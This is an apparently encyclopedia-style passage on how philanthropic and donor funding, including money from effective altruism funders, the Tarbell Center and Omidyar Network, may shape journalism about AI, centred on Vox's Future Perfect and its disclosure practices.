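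Defector overstated ProPublica's grant, reporting $5 million received and $10 million to come when the whole grant was $5 million. It was more accurate about The Intercept, an investigative news site that had received $500,000 of a $4 million grant from the foundation. On 11 November, The Intercept mentioned Bankman-Fried's spending on Flynn without disclosing the grant. The Intercept admitted the mistake to Defector and added a note to its articles that mention Bankman-Fried.

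Vox did better on disclosure. Matthews disclosed the grant within days of its award, and Stewart, who covered business for Vox, disclosed it too. So did *Stop Taking Billionaires at Their Word*, an article from after the collapse that survives under that title on Reader Supported News.

Defector had also emailed Matthews and three members of Vox's communications team to ask how much of the grant Vox had spent and on what, who was deciding what to do with the rest, when they would decide and how they defined "doing good". Nobody replied before publication. In a statement on 19 December, which Defector added to the article, the spokesperson gave the amount spent and the plan for the balance. The spokesperson didn't say who had made the decision or respond to the argument about patronage.

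## Criticism of foundation-funded journalism on AI and effective altruism

Academic research gives some support to Defector's argument that donors influence what newsrooms cover, even when they don't interfere with the articles. But researchers have mostly studied other outlets, and very little of the criticism of philanthropic money in AI reporting is about Future Perfect.

The most detailed study, *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019), is about nonprofit international news. It draws on 74 interviews from 2017 with people at ten foundations, nine intermediaries that pass foundation money on to reporters, and 13 news outlets. One of the foundations was Rockefeller, which paid for Future Perfect's launch in 2018.

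Money from these foundations changed the journalism, although the foundations generally didn't try to influence articles directly. Outlets spent more time on fundraising and paperwork, published more long explanatory pieces and organised more of their coverage around themes that foundations cared about. Most of the outlets needed foundation money to survive, and the researchers expected weaker effects at outlets that didn't. Vox also has income from advertising and members, so the findings apply more to a section that relies on donors for part of its budget than to Vox as a company.

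Researchers know much less about whether foundation funding changes the articles themselves. *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model* (Lincoln, 2025), a literature review, found conflicting results on independence and few studies of news content. *Philanthropy-supported journalism in Europe* (2025) provides figures on donations to British and Spanish media, where US foundations are the dominant donors, but readers can't tell from donation figures how an outlet covered a subject.

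### Which subjects get reporters

A donor can influence coverage by funding a beat, without telling reporters what to write. Scott and colleagues found that foundations mostly funded coverage of themes, such as global health or human trafficking, because the foundations got attention for their causes and journalists could still choose the stories. Press freedom and humanitarian aid received less support.

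Something similar has happened at Future Perfect. BEMC told the tax authorities that its 2024 grant had expanded coverage of AI safety, and the innovation project stopped when Bankman-Fried's funding ended.

Newsrooms usually reply that they only take money for work they already wanted to do. Future Perfect can say this more credibly than most, because its founders set out to choose subjects by their importance, and Matthews was interested in effective altruism before the grants. In 2015, he covered an effective altruism conference for Vox and left worried that the movement was too preoccupied with AI. He later took the risks of AI more seriously, as did many people who had no grant.

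That reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. Suppose an editor wants to cover ten neglected subjects but can afford only four. If donors pay for two more, the donors decide which two, and the editor can still truthfully say the newsroom wanted to cover both.

A better defence is that nobody else would pay for this journalism. Investigative journalism has long depended on subsidies from more profitable reporting, as Lincoln notes, and advertisers have little reason to sponsor articles about malaria or the treatment of chickens. If an article about chickens would not exist without a donor, the donor's choice of subject does readers little harm. The choice matters more on a contested subject such as AI regulation, where extra reporting on one set of concerns can affect a political dispute.

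Someone could test this by counting Future Perfect's articles. If AI safety took up the same share of them before and after the 2024 grant, the money probably mattered less than BEMC's return suggests. An increase would be harder to interpret, since almost every newsroom wrote more about AI after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Animal welfare would be a cleaner test because it had no comparable boom in coverage. If coverage of farm animals rose and fell with the grants for it, that would be good evidence that donors were deciding what got covered.

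### Keeping a donor willing to renew

An editor who hopes for another grant has a reason not to annoy the donor, even if the donor never contacts the newsroom. In Ntibinyane's study of investigative outlets in Africa, which Scott and colleagues cite, journalists worried that funders who disliked their editorial approach wouldn't renew their grants. Ntibinyane called this "passive editorial interference".

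In the US, Ferrucci and Nelson interviewed 40 people at nonprofit newsrooms and the foundations that fund them. In a Columbia Journalism Review article about the study, they quoted one person who said that to be sure of keeping the money, "I would have to reinvent this place every year or so." This is pressure to please funders by doing something new rather than by going easy on their friends, so an editor could give in to it and still publish harsh articles about a donor's investments.

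Foundations also have a selfish reason to leave editors alone. Several funders in the 2017 interviews wanted to support outlets that readers trusted, because those outlets had more influence. A foundation that pressured its grantees would damage the trust that made them influential.

The same researchers tested some of this at IRIN, a humanitarian news outlet. *Donor Power and the News* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2017) followed IRIN for a year as it moved from United Nations funding to a private foundation run by a Malaysian billionaire. *“Doing good” and “looking good” in global humanitarian reporting* concluded that the donor's wish to look good may have had some effect on how IRIN pursued its mission, but didn't appear to make it less willing to do public service journalism. This is mildly reassuring, though the finding covers only one outlet over one year.

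Future Perfect's own independence had a small test in July 2023, when Matthews disclosed McClave's investment in Anthropic just after BEMC's first commitment had run out. BEMC renewed its funding the following year, so the disclosure evidently didn't end the funding. But McClave may not have minded, and disclosing an investment is much milder than investigating the company. A damaging exposé of Anthropic followed by another BEMC grant would be far better evidence of independence.

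Having several donors would also help. *Role of philanthropy grows in American journalism*, a Maryland Today article on a 2023 survey of funders and newsrooms, compares this to old newspapers, which had so many advertisers that none could exert undue influence. Future Perfect has had one dominant donor on the public record since 2021. Vox's other income offers some protection, but losing BEMC would hurt the section much more than the company.

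### Reporters, sources and grantmakers who know each other

Grants often begin with personal contacts. Foundation staff told Scott and colleagues that they met news organisations at conferences or through mutual friends, and that both sides then talked privately until they found "areas of alignment". A Gates Foundation officer said these talks sometimes took a year, and in one case almost three.

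Some journalists at Future Perfect belonged to the same movement as their sources and attended the same conferences. Its two best-known writers have since taken jobs close to that movement. Matthews moved to Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which was set up to manage the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Piper moved to The Argument, a centre-left publication. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Open Philanthropy put $1 million into The Argument in June 2025 to support journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth".

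Matthews's and Piper's job moves don't show that anyone influenced their work at Vox. Both were effective altruists while they were there, and people tend to look for jobs with organisations they agree with. Coefficient Giving isn't among Future Perfect's listed major donors, so it had no known grant to withhold. Piper's link is weaker because she works for a publication that Coefficient Giving backed, rather than for Coefficient Giving itself. The moves would look much worse if either journalist had been discussing a job with their future employer while covering it, but there is no public sign of that.

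A reporter might still avoid antagonizing a possible future employer. This is an old problem in journalism, and it applies just as much to technology reporters who later do public relations for technology companies. It may be worse in effective altruism because the movement is small and a few funders pay for much of it.

Friendships could matter more than jobs. Reporters who spend time with people in one movement will hear its arguments at their strongest, and may come to think that its critics aren't worth calling. Disclosure does little about this. Transformer, an AI publication mostly funded by Coefficient Giving, promises in its *Editorial standards and ethics* to disclose romantic and financial conflicts but specifically excludes friendships. The exclusion is reasonable, since listing every reporter's friends would be absurd.

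Knowing effective altruism well also improves reporting on it, as Piper's interview with Bankman-Fried showed. Counting the people quoted in Future Perfect's AI articles would be more informative than listing the jobs its journalists took later. If Future Perfect quoted outside critics about as often as other newsrooms did, the concern that it relies on a closed circle of like-minded people would look much weaker.

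### Vox's growth coverage

In early December 2025, Vox announced The Case for Growth, a series on economic growth supported by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation of the billionaire former energy trader John Arnold. Adam Johnson attacked the series in an article for The Real News, which Radio Free republished as *How Vox’s new Silicon Valley-funded ‘Abundance’ vertical aligns with Silicon Valley’s political priorities*.

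Johnson's main point was about energy. Arnold joined Meta's board in February 2024 and later told an interviewer he thought the company wanted someone with energy expertise because AI data centres need so much power. Vox's new series argued for increasing the energy supply and presented AI as a source of prosperity. Johnson credited Vox with naming its funder at the end of every article, but wanted it to explain how Arnold and Meta could benefit from the policies it was promoting.

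The request for fuller disclosure is fair, at least for articles about electricity or AI. Most readers won't learn of the connection to Meta from "Arnold Ventures funds this series." One more sentence would fix this, and Vox already mentions that BEMC's main funder invested in Anthropic.

Johnson is less convincing on whether the money changed what Vox published. He showed that the articles suited Arnold, but he also wrote that enthusiasm for free markets had been "baked into" Vox since its founding. If so, Vox might have made the same arguments without Arnold's money, though less often. He also pointed out that Meta had begun publicising its clean energy plans the day before Vox's announcement, but the timing does not prove a connection.

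The article doesn't include a response from Vox. Vox says in its ethics guidelines that philanthropic grants don't influence its content. This doesn't address Johnson's request, because readers may want to know about a funder's interests even if the funder has no say over the articles.

Johnson criticises Vox without mentioning Future Perfect. But the two projects share at least one person, Bryan Walsh, who wrote two of the articles Johnson criticised and has also edited Future Perfect. Walsh has therefore worked on Vox coverage supported by two donors who had ties to rival AI companies, Arnold to Meta and McClave to Anthropic. Those ties could push coverage in different directions, which is somewhat reassuring, but both donors have reasons to want AI companies to succeed.

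### The Tarbell Center

The largest recent dispute is about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporters to cover AI at established newsrooms. In the autumn of 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that one of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was also a Tarbell donor. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

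OpenAI was right about the disclosure, which NBC should have included from the start. But Tani reported that OpenAI was frustrated with who had paid for the reporting, not with the reporting itself. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the journalism instead of addressing its findings. He said Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Coefficient Giving also said it was not involved in coverage decisions.

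Tani accepted that the fellows had produced legitimate scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but thought editors should be wary of reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on media ethics in nonprofits declined Tani's request for an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

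The Washington Examiner went further, arguing that the fellows amplified their donors' concerns. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. This is weak evidence that the donors influenced the coverage, because the Examiner didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, and it counted articles about deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which newsrooms without Tarbell money also cover heavily.

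Its more telling example is NBC, which took on its fellow about a month before announcing major layoffs. Outside money can therefore protect coverage of one subject while a newsroom cuts others, even if editors treat the fellow like everyone else.

*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reported in October that Tarbell aims to give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a video show by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose in partnership with NPR, received $480,000. Tarbell's earlier grants totalled only about $400,000 over four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

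Most of Tarbell's own money comes from one place. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026:

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
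| Seven others | About $39,000 | Under 1% |

The Future of Life Institute, the donor in the NBC dispute, is a minor one. Tarbell depends far more on Coefficient Giving.

Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell has one firewall between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms it funds. Tarbell also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. These are good rules, and the disclosure threshold makes Tarbell's funding easier to check than Future Perfect's. But they can't remove the incentive to keep funders happy, because a newsroom may want another grant from Tarbell, and Tarbell will almost certainly want another from Coefficient Giving.

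Tarbell publishes its funding priorities, which include accountability reporting on leading AI companies, lobbying, AI policy, Chinese AI, effects on jobs and AI's "transformative potential". Many foundations in the 2017 interviews avoided publishing such lists because they feared newsrooms would change their plans to match. Tarbell's approach carries that risk, but it also lets outsiders see what the funder wants, which is hard when a grant is arranged privately.

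Tarbell has been equally frank about the results it hopes for. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a recruitment post on the EA Forum, says that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold AI companies accountable. A good reporter might do both, but many editors would be uncomfortable hiring someone to promote engagement with policy proposals. Tarbell says it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and their understanding of AI, not for ideology.

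AI companies pay for journalism too. Abu-Fadel notes that OpenAI has supported the American Journalism Project and a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, and Vox Media licenses its archive to OpenAI. If outside money is a reason to distrust AI reporting, OpenAI's money is too.

Tarbell isn't among Future Perfect's listed major donors either. People at Vox Media defended the fellowships when speaking to Tani, but they were referring to The Verge, then a sister publication of Vox.

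### Disclosure after the money stops

Jasmine Sun writes about AI for *The New York Times*. In November 2026, critics complained that readers hadn't been told about her earlier funding from Tarbell and Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam.

The Omidyar funding was public. Omidyar Network (2026) announced in January that Sun would be one of nine reporters in residence for six months, covering the communities and values behind the AI industry. It said the reporters kept full editorial control. Her work had already appeared in the *Times*. The programme's listing, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered each reporter $50,000, including travel, and access to Omidyar's staff, grantees and partners.

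A public announcement isn't much use to someone reading a newspaper article ten months later, because they have no reason to look for it. But freelance writers often have many funders over a career, and a note listing all of them would soon become useless. A sensible rule would require disclosure of funding from the past year or two when the funder has a stake in the subject. Omidyar has such a stake because it has invested in Anthropic.

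*The Guardian* ran into the same problem with an Omidyar-supported series on AI and work. BizPac Review, a conservative site, says in *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest allegations* (2026) that the newspaper didn't disclose Omidyar's investment in Anthropic at first and added the disclosure later. Vox handled disclosure better with McClave.

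These complaints are about other publications, but Vox's rule has the same weakness, because it covers only current grants.
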